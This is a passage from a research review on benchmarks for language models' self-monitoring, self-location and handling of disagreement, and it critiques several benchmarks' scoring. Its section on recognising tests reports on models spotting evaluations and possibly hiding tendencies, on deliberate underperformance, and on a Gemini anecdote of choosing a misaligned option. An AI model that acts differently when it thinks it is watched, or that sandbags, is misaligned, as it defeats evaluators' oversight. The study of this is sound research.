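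Lindsey requires a report to be accurate, to depend causally on the state it describes, and not to be something the model could infer from its own earlier words. He believes his experiments meet these requirements in some cases. He also requires the model to have an internal representation of the state as a state, but leaves finding one to future work. Singh and colleagues have a similar requirement. They want behaviour that a simple alarm would not produce, and evidence of a separate monitoring process inside the network. They consider this realistic because researchers can observe every step of a language model's computation, which they cannot do with a brain.

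Gemma 3 27B would be a good model to start with, since Macar and colleagues have traced its detection circuit and Singh and colleagues have run gaslight trials on it. Researchers could record the evidence carriers during injection and gaslight trials. If a suggestive prompt activated them as strongly as an injection did, the model would have only a general signal that something was odd. If they responded only to injections, the model would contain a distinction that doesn't show up in its answers. Researchers could then disable the carriers and check whether the model stopped reporting injections but could still discuss the concepts and do its other tasks.

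A dedicated alarm could pass that test too. That explanation would be less plausible if the model used the signal for something other than answering the question. For example, researchers could inject a concept that biases the model's judgment of a job applicant, without mentioning injections, and see whether the model gives that judgment less weight when it detects the disturbance.

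## Knowing which system one is and where one stands

Concept injection tests whether a model can detect something inside itself, while self-location is the ability to recognise its place in the world, such as which system it is. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) call much the same ability situational awareness, and describe it as recognising one's operating phase and constraints. They add that researchers have largely overlooked a related ability, recognising whom one is talking to.

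A system can recite facts about AI without applying them to itself. For example, a chatbot may correctly state that chatbots like it keep no memory between conversations and still tell a user that it will remember their name next week. A good test therefore needs tasks that a system cannot solve with general knowledge about AI alone, and such tasks are hard to find.

### The Situational Awareness Dataset

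Laine and colleagues, who devised the German-or-English test described earlier, published it in 2024 as part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). The dataset has 16 tasks in seven categories, including facts about the model, its influence on the world and the stages of its development. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD*, an online collection of models' answers, includes these examples:

- The model counts the tokens in a string of rare words. The right answer for "Bramantesque procrastination lit" is seven. The words themselves don't show where one token ends and the next begins.
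- The model predicts how it responded to an earlier prompt. One prompt broke off in the middle of a sentence about a fight "at Differ", and the right prediction was "Arena".
- The model sees two texts by different authors, then two more by the same authors, and has to match them up.

An outsider could solve some of these tasks. Another model might guess "Arena", and a model can match texts by style without knowing which author it is. Some questions begin with a reminder that the model is a large language model, so it only has to work out what follows from that. Many of the models in the collection, such as Llama 2 and Claude Instant, are long out of date, but newer benchmarks still use the questions.

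### What AwarenessBench scores

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built *AwarenessBench* from SAD questions and material from many other datasets. Its 14,381 items cover 15 functions in four groups: metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. They tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025. Each group score is the average of its function scores, and the overall score is the average of the four group scores. Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first and DeepSeek R1 second.

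Seven of the functions, which together make up 44 percent of the overall score, are mostly first-order tasks, such as answering causal questions about news stories, judging social customs and planning how to stack blocks. The other eight are closer to self-monitoring and self-location, but a model could do well on each of them by simpler means.

| Function | What the model does | What counts as a good score | A simpler way to do well |
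|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-monitoring | Solves a puzzle, then lists the conditions it used | Listing exactly the conditions the puzzle requires | Work out the required conditions from the puzzle |
| Meta-evaluation | Rates its confidence in an answer | A low ECE | Always state its average accuracy |
| Meta-reporting | Rates itself on 18 statements from a human questionnaire | High self-ratings | Rate itself highly |
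| Knowledge boundary | Answers a question and separately says whether it can solve it | A yes or no that matches the result | Be good at the questions and always say yes |
| Minimal self | Answers questions such as whether it needs three meals a day | Accuracy | Recite facts about AI |
| Self-recognition | Distinguishes its own text from human text | Accuracy | Know how AI text usually reads |
| Self-image | States a preference, such as a favourite ice cream, ten times | Giving the same answer | Produce little variety |
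| Stage judgement | Says whether a text belongs to training, testing or ordinary use | Accuracy | Know what each kind of text looks like |

Only the minimal self, self-recognition and stage judgement tests measure self-location directly, and they account for less than a fifth of the overall score. Models did best on minimal self, averaging about 81 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Li and colleagues suspect that the high score reflects safety training and instructions from developers not to claim human experiences.

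The format of a conversation can change how a model describes itself. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) studied eight open models with up to nine billion parameters. The models produced more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI", and fewer phrases such as "I feel", when the text was in the standard chat format. In three of the models, Maczan found a direction in the hidden states that controlled this difference. Adding it produced the disclaimers even without the chat format. Self-ratings like those in meta-reporting may therefore depend partly on the format.

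The Self-image score is the sum of the squared shares of each answer, so a model that answers "vanilla" seven times and "chocolate" three times scores 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. A model that always answers "vanilla" scores 1, even if it has no stable view of itself and "vanilla" is just the most likely word.

### The knowledge-boundary score

The knowledge-boundary function looks like a direct test of self-monitoring. The model answers 453 very hard questions from GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. In a separate conversation, it sees each question again and says whether it knows how to solve it. The score is the share of questions on which this yes or no matches the result. If *a* is the model's accuracy,

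$$\text{score} = a \cdot P(\text{yes} \mid \text{right}) + (1-a) \cdot P(\text{no} \mid \text{wrong})$$

For a model that always says yes, the first probability is 1 and the second is 0, so the score equals its accuracy. Suppose Model E gets 70 percent of the questions right and always says yes. Model F gets 50 percent right, and says yes to 70 percent of its right answers and no to 70 percent of its wrong ones. Both score 70, but only Model F's replies contain information about which answers are wrong. A third model that got 10 percent right and always said no would score 90.

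A simple average of the two probabilities would avoid this. It would give Model F a score of 70 and any model that always gave the same answer a score of 50.

Li and colleagues report that models consistently beat the random baselines. They put the baseline for knowledge boundary at 20.2, but a model that chose yes or no by coin toss would average 50 whatever its accuracy. An appendix lists each model's self-awareness results on the functions that people also took. Knowledge boundary is the only self-awareness function among these, so the results must be for it. They range from 23.6 for Claude 3 Haiku to 65.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking. Thirteen of the 18 models did worse than a coin toss, probably because they said yes to many questions they had got wrong.

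### The comparison with people

Li and colleagues gave 153 of the questions to 36 people: 12 engineers, 12 doctoral students and 12 high-school students. The engineers averaged 66.7 overall, the doctoral students 65.8 and the high-school students 62.7. The best model scored 66.8 on the same functions and the median model 57.9. The median model was especially weak on metacognition and self-awareness, where even the lowest-scoring group of people beat it by 18.1 percent and 50.6 percent respectively.

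Part of the self-awareness gap comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. They left out minimal self and self-image because these don't transfer to people. For self-recognition, they gave every group 100 because all three people in a pilot study had perfect scores. The only remaining measure was knowledge boundary, which they tested in people with only 15 questions. A high-school student who could solve none of them, and said so every time, would score 100. That would be accurate self-knowledge, but it is easier than knowing which half of the questions one can solve.

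The choice of questions also favoured people. For the social and causal functions, the researchers removed any question that three reference models had all answered correctly. The remaining questions are harder for models but not necessarily for people.

Some of the results are hard to reconcile. According to the paper, the median model beat the best human group by 26.9 percent on social awareness, yet it beat people on only one individual function, stage judgement, which isn't part of social awareness.

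### Family, version and ability

A model that can tell its own text from a human's may only be recognising AI writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models to identify which model had written a text. Only four named themselves at all, and accuracy was rarely above chance. The models tended to name the GPT and Claude families, and often attributed high-quality text to them. They seem to have relied more on the reputations of well-known models than on recognising their own work.

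*who do llms self identify as* raises the possibility that the identities models claim do not match the boundaries between models, in which case models from different companies might share values or ways of failing. Results may also depend on the service that runs the model. Claude Opus 4.8's results differed significantly between Google's Vertex service and Anthropic's own, though Claude Sonnet 4.6's did not.

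In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, and let them give several guesses with probabilities. The models had no system prompt, the hidden instructions that normally tell a chatbot its name. They identified their family correctly, but not their tier, such as Haiku or Opus, or their version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5.

A model's failure to identify its version number is weak evidence about its self-monitoring. It can't discover the number by examining its own reasoning, just as a person can't discover their passport number by introspection. It has to learn the number from training text or its instructions.

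Variengien's results on ability are more relevant. Recent models underestimated their own abilities. The powerful Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Variengien then let models use the web and write code to test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came when a model found the date its knowledge ended and concluded that it must have been released later.

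That conclusion counts as self-location because the model uses a fact about itself to work out which system it is, though an outsider with the same evidence could draw it too. The models learned much less from their own performance, which is the evidence a self-monitoring system should be able to use. However, a model that solves a problem can infer little about its rank unless it knows how other models do on it. Variengien, who describes the experiments as quick, suggests that models base their view of themselves mainly on descriptions of older models in their training text.

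The question of which system a model is may also have more than one right answer. *The Artificial Self* points out that a model can identify with its weights (its trained parameters), with a persona or with a model family. Telling a model to adopt one of these identities changed its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. A test therefore has to specify what "you" means. AwarenessBench does this in its minimal-self questions by telling the model that "you" refers to the AI itself.

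### Position in time

A model can also be wrong about where its knowledge ends. This matters to financial analysts who test models by having them "predict" past events, because a model that remembers the outcome isn't predicting it. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinDendro, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell which outcomes they already know. It covers 2,226 American economic facts from 1999 to 2026, including inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions.

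In one version of each question, the model only picks a value, such as whether inflation in June 2023 was 3.0, 3.4, 3.2 or 2.8 percent. In another, each value appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once with a statement that the model is guessing. To measure knowledge, the researchers left out the 47 percent of numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. They also weighted the interest-rate decisions so that always answering "unchanged" would score no better than chance. After these adjustments, chance accuracy was about 27 percent.

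| Model | Right | Estimated knowledge | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 22% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 12% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The table's estimates of knowledge correct accuracy for lucky guesses. If a model knows a share *k* of the facts and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *k* + 0.27(1 − *k*), which gives *k* = 0.67 for GPT-5. The comparison with claims is approximate, because Qian and colleagues calculated the claim rates from all the facts, including those they left out when measuring knowledge.

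GPT-5 chooses the right answer much more often than it claims to know it, whereas Llama and Qwen do the reverse. Some of GPT-5's caution may be reasonable. On share prices, it chose the right value 59 percent of the time but claimed to know it only 5 percent of the time. A person who picked a price from four options because it looked familiar might also say they didn't know it.

GPT-5 is better at judging when its knowledge ends than at judging which earlier facts it knows. Its accuracy and the share of facts it claimed to know both dropped for facts from the third quarter of 2024, which matches the cutoff OpenAI published. It said it did not know any of the 231 facts from after that point. It also denied knowing 46 percent of the earlier facts, but got 75 percent of those right.

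Llama's accuracy fell to chance for events after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know about events up to early 2023, which is closer to its published cutoff of December 2023. Its claims may therefore reflect what it learned about its cutoff more than its recall of events. The exact dates depend on the researchers' thresholds. For GPT-4o, a different threshold widened the gap between the two dates from one quarter to six quarters.

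Qian and colleagues also told the models to assume an earlier date and answer as they would have then. GPT-5's claims to know the outcome fell from 39 to 1 percent, but its accuracy hardly changed, from 76 to 75 percent. When asked to predict Intel's January 2021 closing price as of the end of December 2020, it said it did not know the outcome but chose the correct value, $55.51. The instruction called for denying knowledge, so the denials are not necessarily a failure of self-monitoring. But GPT-5 could only describe itself as being at the earlier date, and could not reason from that date without using what it had learned since.

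### Recognising a test

Knowing one's setting includes knowing whether one is being tested. AwarenessBench measures this with stage judgement. In one item, the model is given a request for keywords for a scientific abstract and must classify it as pretraining, fine-tuning, evaluation or deployment. Li and colleagues call this ability a "double-edged sword". It is a form of self-location, but a model that recognises an evaluation could hide tendencies that would appear in real use. Correct stage judgements raise a model's overall score, even though the same ability makes its other results less trustworthy.

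Suppose a model withdraws 60 percent of its wrong answers when it classifies a question as a test and 20 percent when it doesn't. If it classifies three-quarters of the benchmark questions as tests, it will withdraw 50 percent of its wrong answers on the benchmark. If it never mistakes ordinary use for a test, it will withdraw only 20 percent of its wrong answers to users. The benchmark would accurately measure the model's behaviour during testing but overstate how often it withdraws wrong answers in ordinary use.

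Developers and outside evaluators have reported that recent models sometimes write in their reasoning traces that a scenario looks like a test. Li and colleagues also cite research from 2024 showing that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* describes an instance in which Gemini recognised a "clear AI safety sandbox" and still chose the misaligned option. The post attributes this to the model predicting what would fit the scenario. This is a single anecdote, but it shows why researchers can't assume that recognising a test inflates every score.

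Most of the self-monitoring tests in earlier sections don't look like ordinary use. Few users ask a chatbot to choose between KEEP and WITHDRAW, and Lindsey told Claude that a researcher might inject thoughts into it. Such tests can show what a model can do, but they are weaker evidence of what it does when nobody seems to be testing it.

Researchers need real conversations as well as test questions to measure recognition, because a model that labeled everything a test would catch every test without being able to tell the two apart. The d′ formula described earlier would correct for that bias. Asking the model directly may also make it more likely to label the conversation a test, while reading its trace will miss any recognition that doesn't appear there.

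Researchers can check whether test-like prompts distort the results without knowing if the model recognizes them as tests. They could take questions from real users, present half in their original form and half as an obvious benchmark, and compare how well the model flags its errors in each half.

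## Treating one's own view as one among several

A model can know exactly which system it is and still treat its answer to a disputed question as the only reasonable one. The other sense of perspectival awareness concerns how a model handles views that differ from its own. Psychologists study much the same thing in people and call it wisdom.

### Choosing among strategies

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation cannot solve. These problems may involve values that nobody can put on a single scale or outcomes that nobody can list in advance, or they may lie far outside past experience.

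Object-level strategies produce possible solutions. They include rules of thumb, such as avoiding the worst case, stories about how a situation will unfold, and formal procedures, such as a medical risk score. People also need metacognitive strategies to manage these. They have to find the information a strategy requires, choose when two strategies conflict, and check that the result makes sense. Johnson and colleagues list six metacognitive strategies:

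| Strategy | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Being aware of what one does and doesn't know |
| Scenario flexibility | Considering different ways a situation could unfold |
| Context adaptability | Noticing what makes a situation like or unlike others |
| Epistemic deference | Being willing to defer to other people's expertise |
| Perspective seeking | Drawing on several points of view |
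| Viewpoint balancing | Recognising and integrating conflicting interests |

In one of their examples, a leading cardiologist realises she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms (humility). She asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better (perspective seeking), considers whether the case is too unusual for his expertise to apply (context adaptability), and adopts his view (deference).

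Johnson and colleagues call this group of strategies perspectival metacognition. They distinguish it from monitoring one's memory or checking one's reasoning, which help with questions that have clear answers. A model could therefore withdraw every wrong answer in Cacioli's battery and still be poor at balancing viewpoints.

Johnson and colleagues argue that a benchmark for wisdom has to judge the reasoning as well as the outcome, because a doctor who always gave way to colleagues would have reached the same decision as the cardiologist. Published psychology experiments are a poor basis for such a benchmark because models have probably seen them in training, and most of the experiments measure only outcomes. Johnson and colleagues suggest starting from the dilemmas psychologists use to test wise reasoning in people. Researchers would write new, detailed versions and have people or other models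 score the answers against criteria set in advance. Some dilemmas should be about the AI's own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

### What measures of wise reasoning score

Brienza, Kung and colleagues, in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, review tests of this ability in people. In one kind, participants talk through a conflict, saying what they think will happen next and what the people involved should do. Trained coders then rate the transcript for intellectual humility, recognition of uncertainty and change, attention to other people's perspectives, and the search for compromise. This method is slow and expensive. Questionnaires that ask people how reflective or open-minded they are in general cost less, but make it easy for people to flatter themselves.

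Brienza and colleagues developed a questionnaire that asks people how they thought during a particular conflict in their own lives. In studies with 4,463 people, its scores appeared unrelated to self-deception and the wish to make a good impression, unlike general self-ratings. The same person's scores were only modestly consistent from one situation to another, so a single dilemma reveals little about how wisely someone usually reasons. A chatbot has no conflicts of its own to recall, but researchers can give it dilemmas to reason about.

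Igor Grossmann, who worked on both the questionnaire and the proposals for wise AI, tried this informally in 2024. Robson reports in *Dear AI* that Grossmann gave GPT-4 and Claude Opus problems from an advice column, and his assistants rated the replies. One letter came from a newly married woman whose husband insisted that they go to bed at the same time. GPT-4's reply scored 2 out of 3 each for recognising possible change, seeking compromise and predicting a resolution, but 0 for intellectual humility and for considering different perspectives. It told the couple to respect each other's needs but also called the husband's behaviour controlling.

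Grossmann thought the two models seemed to do better than people on several dimensions, though not on humility. He called the analysis "quick and dirty", and both models are now long out of date. No rigorous study seems to have given people and current models the same dilemmas.

Automated scoring would make it cheaper to test whether a system treats its own view as one among several. *Shadows of wisdom* (Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann, 2024) compared GPT-4 and other models with expert coders at rating 347 adults' accounts of a conflict at work. But Grossmann warns that producing something that resembles wise reasoning is very different from using wise reasoning.

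### Understanding a view, holding one and weighing one

Suppose a model thinks a network fault crashed a server, while an engineer thinks the disk was full. Three abilities are easy to confuse here:

- **Modelling the other belief.** The model can say what the engineer thinks and why. AwarenessBench's theory-of-mind items test this.
- **Marking its own belief as a belief.** The model treats the network fault as something it suspects and could be wrong about.
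- **Giving the other view its proper weight.** The model becomes less confident if the engineer has read the disk logs, and hardly changes its mind if the engineer is guessing.

The proper weight depends on how reliable the other person is. Suppose a model is right with probability *p* on a yes-or-no question, and a critic who is right with probability *q* disagrees. If their errors are independent, the model's confidence should become

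$$P(\text{model right} \mid \text{critic disagrees}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}$$

A model that is 70 percent confident in an answer should drop to 21 percent if a critic who is right 90 percent of the time disagrees, and stay at 70 percent if the critic is right only half the time. If eight independent critics disagree, and each is right 60 percent of the time, the model should drop to 8 percent. If seven of them copied the eighth, they count as one critic, and the model should drop only to 61 percent. A majority can therefore be strong evidence, and moving towards it isn't always a sign of weakness.

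### Telling belief from fact

Suzgun, Zou and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true, though the beliefs were those of users and third parties, not the models' own. They put 13,000 questions to 24 models, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). The newer models in the table are GPT-4o, from May 2024, and those released after it.

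| Measure | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at verifying true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy at verifying false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Reduction in acknowledging a user's belief when it is false | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Reduction in accuracy when a third person's belief is false | 1.6% | 15.5% |

When a user said "I believe that…" and the belief was false, models often corrected the fact instead of acknowledging the belief. Newer models rarely made this mistake with "Mary believes that…", so they can evidently separate belief from fact, but often don't when the belief is the user's.

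Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, studied this failure in ten open-weight models. Each question had the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with the options yes, no and undeterminable. The right answer was always yes. Accuracy was 28 points lower when X was false than when it was true. Replacing "believe" with "vaguely remember" widened the gap to 50 points. Replacing it with "seriously doubt" reversed the gap, with accuracy about 14 points higher when X was false. We would expect this pattern if the models were checking whether X was true instead of answering the question, since it is reasonable to doubt a false statement.

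Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false statements from 48 to 81 percent, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models have the ability but confuse one task with another. The instruction may also have made the models more likely to say yes, and a model that always said yes would score 100 percent. Including questions whose correct answer is no would rule this out.

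In a separate experiment, they guarded against this problem by testing whether the model could still judge whether X itself was true. Reducing Llama 3.1 8B's attention to X raised its accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59 to 71 percent, while its accuracy at recognising that the same kind of statement was false fell only from 83 to 80 percent. The other models showed smaller, mixed or no effects.

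Neither study shows whether a model treats its own beliefs as beliefs. A better test might be whether it plans for being wrong. In the server example, the model could suggest checking the disk before anyone replaces the network equipment.

### How MEDLEY-BENCH works

*Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 models seven tasks adapted from cognitive psychology, covering abilities such as prediction, memory and belief updating in a changing environment. The models fell into three clear tiers of performance and had particular trouble with meta-reflection, which concerns how they monitor their own beliefs. Like other earlier tests of belief updating, the benchmark did not focus on disagreement.

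Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues (2026), in *MEDLEY-BENCH*, test what models do when others disagree with them. The benchmark has 130 problems in medical diagnosis, system troubleshooting, code review, architecture design and statistics. The researchers designed 100 of them to have no single right answer. Each problem contains five claims, and the model rates its confidence in each on a five-level scale that runs from 0.1 to 0.9. It does so three times, in separate conversations:

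1. It analyses the problem alone.
2. It sees its first answer again and reviews it privately. The prompt asks which claim it is least sure of, what the best argument is against its most confident claim, and whether it has contradicted itself.
3. It sees its first answer together with eight anonymous answers from other AI models and a summary of the majority view on each claim.

The private review separates the effect of other opinions from the effect of thinking again. Suppose a model's confidence in a claim falls from 0.7 to 0.5 after it sees the other answers. If its confidence also fell to 0.5 in the private review, the other answers probably made no difference.

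However, the review prompt strongly encourages revision. In a check with five models, the models revised 37 percent of their claims after a general request to review the analysis, and 96 percent after the three questions. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that they measure prompted reconsideration, and that a model may not reconsider unprompted.

### Good revision and giving in

The overall score gives equal weight to three parts. Reflective updating measures whether a model changes its confidence selectively and in proportion to the disagreement. Social robustness measures how it responds to the majority. Epistemic articulation measures how well it explains itself. The updating and robustness scores come entirely or mostly from the confidence ratings, while the articulation score relies mainly on other models as judges.

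To distinguish good revision from giving in, the researchers need to know when the majority is right. They took the majority view among 28 mid-sized models and had three stronger models check it. The largest component of the robustness score then compares the model's confidence after the private review with its confidence after seeing the other answers:

| Majority view | What the model does | Points |
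|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Moves away from it | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Holds its position | 0.75 |
| Wrong | Moves towards it | 0.1 |
| Right | Moves towards it | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Right | Holds its position under strong pressure | 0.3 |
| Right | Moves away from it | 0.2 |

These points favour models that follow the majority. The researchers reversed the scoring where the majority was wrong, but this applied to only 43 of the 500 claims in the 100 ambiguous problems. A model that always moved towards the majority would average at least 0.55 on these problems, while one that never moved would average about 0.34. Other components of the score partly offset this by penalising models that follow the number of analysts. It is also odd to treat one direction as correct on problems chosen for having no single right answer.

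The benchmark also reports four abilities adapted from DeepMind's taxonomy: monitoring, control (which here includes resisting unjustified pressure), evaluation of the quality of reasoning, and self-regulation. Three judge models from different families rate the written answers on ten dimensions, which Abtahi and colleagues group into these abilities. A single factor, which they call a general articulation factor, explained 80 percent of the variation between models on these dimensions. The four abilities may therefore largely reflect one skill at writing about reasoning.

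### Larger models explain disagreement better

Of the 35 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came first with 62.2 out of 100. The larger GPT-5.4 came 13th with 58.7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came 15th. Abtahi and colleagues' main conclusion is that evaluation improves with model size while control does not. Their own results do not support this well:

| Model | Evaluation | Control | Social robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
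| GPT-4.1 Nano | 46.3 | 62.1 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2 | 67.1 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 38.9 | 39.6 | 55.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 69.7 | 76.0 | 56.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 72.9 | 80.1 | 58.1 |

In both families, control and evaluation rise together, but social robustness hardly changes. The larger models seem to write better about disagreement without adjusting their confidence more appropriately when they encounter it.

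The ranking mostly reflects how well the models wrote. Among the 34 models that completed every problem, articulation scores ranged from 42.9 to 78.9, while scores for updating and robustness each varied by only about 10 points. Llama 4 Scout came 33rd, although its updating score was less than a point below Haiku's and its robustness score less than four points below. If Scout had matched Haiku's articulation score, its overall score would have risen from 49.6 to about 60, near the top of the ranking.

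Abtahi and colleagues also report that evaluation was every model's weakest ability, and interpret this as a gap between knowing and doing. But in their detailed results, both Claude models score lower on self-regulation than on evaluation. Where evaluation does come last, the reason may be that the judges marked its dimensions more strictly.

### Following arguments or following the count

A follow-up with 11 models tested more directly whether a model weighs what others say. On the 30 problems with known answers, the researchers reversed the summary of the majority view but left the eight answers unchanged. A model's score should stay about the same if it relies on the arguments, but change if it relies on the summary.

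Gemini 3 Flash's and Claude Haiku 4.5's scores changed by only 0.2 points, while Mistral Small 3.1's rose by 11.6 and Qwen3-8B's by 7.3. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that the contradiction forced the two smaller models to reason independently. A simpler explanation is that the reversed summary was often right. These problems contain persuasive but incorrect reasoning, and the judges had not confirmed the original majority view on 69 of the 150 claims.

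A model that ignored every analyst would also be unaffected by the reversal, so the researchers ran another condition in which each model saw only two weak answers instead of eight. Gemini 3 Flash and Haiku lost 2.7 and 2.6 points, which suggests that they had been using the better arguments. However, articulation scores reward models for discussing the analysts' answers, and the models had fewer answers to discuss in this condition, so the loss is weaker evidence than it looks.

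In the ordinary test, a judge had rated whether each model justified its revisions by citing arguments or by noting that most analysts agreed. Models that cited arguments gained less when the summary was reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.82. This was the only one of the judge's ten dimensions that predicted the change, and the researchers had chosen the 11 models to differ widely, so the relationship may be weaker among models in general.

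The reversal changes the count and holds the arguments fixed. Researchers could also keep the count at six analysts against two and move the strongest argument to the other side. A model that weighs arguments should then change its confidence. It may reasonably respond to the count as well, but less when the analysts are similar models that are likely to share errors.

### Humble prose without weighing

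The main objection to measuring perspectival awareness is that a model can write humble, many-sided prose without weighing the views it describes. It can list three viewpoints, admit that it may be wrong, and recommend what it would have recommended anyway. Tests that rate only the text, including those adapted from human wise-reasoning studies, are vulnerable to this. MEDLEY-BENCH's articulation score is also vulnerable. Part of it counts three-word phrases that the model shares with the analysts, so a model could raise its score by copying their wording.

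Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, look for humility in what agents do. An agent here is a model with tools, such as web search, that works through a task in steps. The researchers choose questions on which the model's belief conflicts with the evidence, or on which two sources conflict, and compare them with questions where there is no such conflict. They score three behaviours:

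- *Identify* measures whether the agent notices a conflict before its final answer, and penalises it for reporting conflicts that aren't there.
- *Solve* measures whether it then makes a new tool call and finishes the task without repeating earlier calls.
- *Escalate* measures how often it admits uncertainty when its final answer is wrong.

The comparison questions penalize indiscriminate doubt only on *Identify*, and only to a degree. If half the questions contained a conflict, an agent that always reported one would still score 67 percent, because the score combines precision with the share of conflicts found. *Escalate* doesn't use the comparison questions or count right answers, so an agent that ended every reply with "I may be wrong" would score 100 percent.

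The results suggest that this weakness matters. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90 percent on *Identify* in one set of difficult web searches, but often mentioned no doubt when its final answer was wrong. Sun and colleagues then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On another set of questions, GPT-5's *Escalate* score rose from 1.6 to 60.7 percent, while its accuracy fell from 30 to 23 percent. The agent became much more willing to express doubt, but the score doesn't show whether it also doubted its correct answers. Researchers could check this by scoring expressions of doubt on correct answers too, just as the withdraw delta compares withdrawals of wrong and correct answers.

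*Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (Piran, 2026) proposes a test that gives no credit for tone. A model advises on a decision while new information arrives in stages. Experts and people affected by the decision agree beforehand which recommendations are acceptable at each stage and which changes are material. For example, a new audit finding may call for a different recommendation, but a more insistent request does not. The model earns credit for responding properly to material changes and for keeping its recommendation after other changes, unless that recommendation was poor to begin with.

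Raters score each response from 0 to 4. Acknowledging a consideration that has no effect on the decision earns only 1, and cautious words or lists of affected people earn nothing unless they influence the recommendation. In Piran's example, a model scores 3 for its use of evidence if it recommends releasing some corrected data because an audit has resolved the only known risk. It scores 4 if it also says that any new finding of that risk should reopen the review.

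A drawback is that the test relies heavily on the panel's judgment of what is material. Piran allows several sets of standards where reasonable people disagree, and scores the model separately against each. He has not yet tried the full test on models. To validate it, he wants to see whether the scores predict the quality of later decisions better than general capability does. In a simplified simulation, a study with eight model families detected a modest improvement in prediction only 51 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for a study with twelve.

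## Scoring the written reasoning itself

The most direct way to study how a model reasons is to read its reasoning trace. Researchers have labelled the steps in traces, checked whether the beliefs in them change rationally, counted phrases that suggest reflection, and had other models grade the text.

### Labelling the steps

Psychologists have long asked people to think aloud while solving a problem, then labelled each remark with the mental operation it expresses. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, did this with models on a large scale. They drew 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science:

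| Group | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of valid reasoning | 4 | Logical coherence |
| Metacognitive controls | 5 | Self-awareness, strategy selection, evaluation |
| Ways of organising knowledge | 7 | Causal, temporal, hierarchical |
| Operations | 12 | Verification, backtracking |

Self-awareness here means assessing what one knows, what one can do and whether the task is solvable. Verification means checking a single step, and evaluation means judging whether the reasoning as a whole is on track.

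GPT-4.1 rated each element as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2) in 192,212 traces from 18 models. For comparison, the researchers collected 1,346 traces of people thinking aloud about 30 problems and 450 model traces on the same problems. They adjusted the scores for length, since longer traces contain more of almost everything.

Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, usually more often. The main exceptions were two metacognitive controls, self-awareness and awareness of context, which were 8 and 22 percent more common in people. On less clearly defined problems, people showed slightly more self-awareness and the models showed less. The models also checked their work less on these problems, perhaps because developers train them largely on questions with checkable answers.

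A reader could often tell from a person's muddled account that something had gone wrong, but the models' mistaken reasoning read almost as smoothly as their correct reasoning. People's coherence score averaged 1.81 when they were right and 1.02 when they were wrong, while for models the difference was only 0.18. The models' wrong traces did contain less checking. Verification took up a 71 percent smaller share of the reasoning than in correct traces, and evaluation took up a 44 percent smaller share.

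The labels are a rough guide to self-monitoring. In one problem, the reader has to imagine feeling hurt by a friend who is slow to answer texts. One participant explained that "timely texting is important to me", in a passage labelled as self-awareness, though the remark is about the participant's feelings, not the reliability of their reasoning. A model given the same problem wrote about "the user" from outside, so some of the human lead in self-awareness may come from how people approached the task. People also showed slightly more self-awareness when they were wrong, sometimes remarking that they were bad at this type of problem, so a high score isn't always a good sign.

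Labels can also depend heavily on wording. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) tells its judge to count a step as reflection only if it explicitly refers to the model's own reasoning, as in "Let me reconsider". A model that redid a calculation without saying so and found a mistake would get no credit under this rule.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the form of reasoning affects the result. They turned the sequences of elements most associated with success into instructions for each type of problem. With these instructions, the five strongest models gained 9.7 points of accuracy on poorly defined problems, while the five weakest lost 3.6 points across all problems. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the instructions and also wrote the reference answers for questions without a checkable answer, so the instructions may have raised scores partly by making the answers more like Claude's. This objection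 applies less to the strongest models' gain of 5.9 points on well-defined problems, which mostly have checkable answers.

### A rule for changing one's mind

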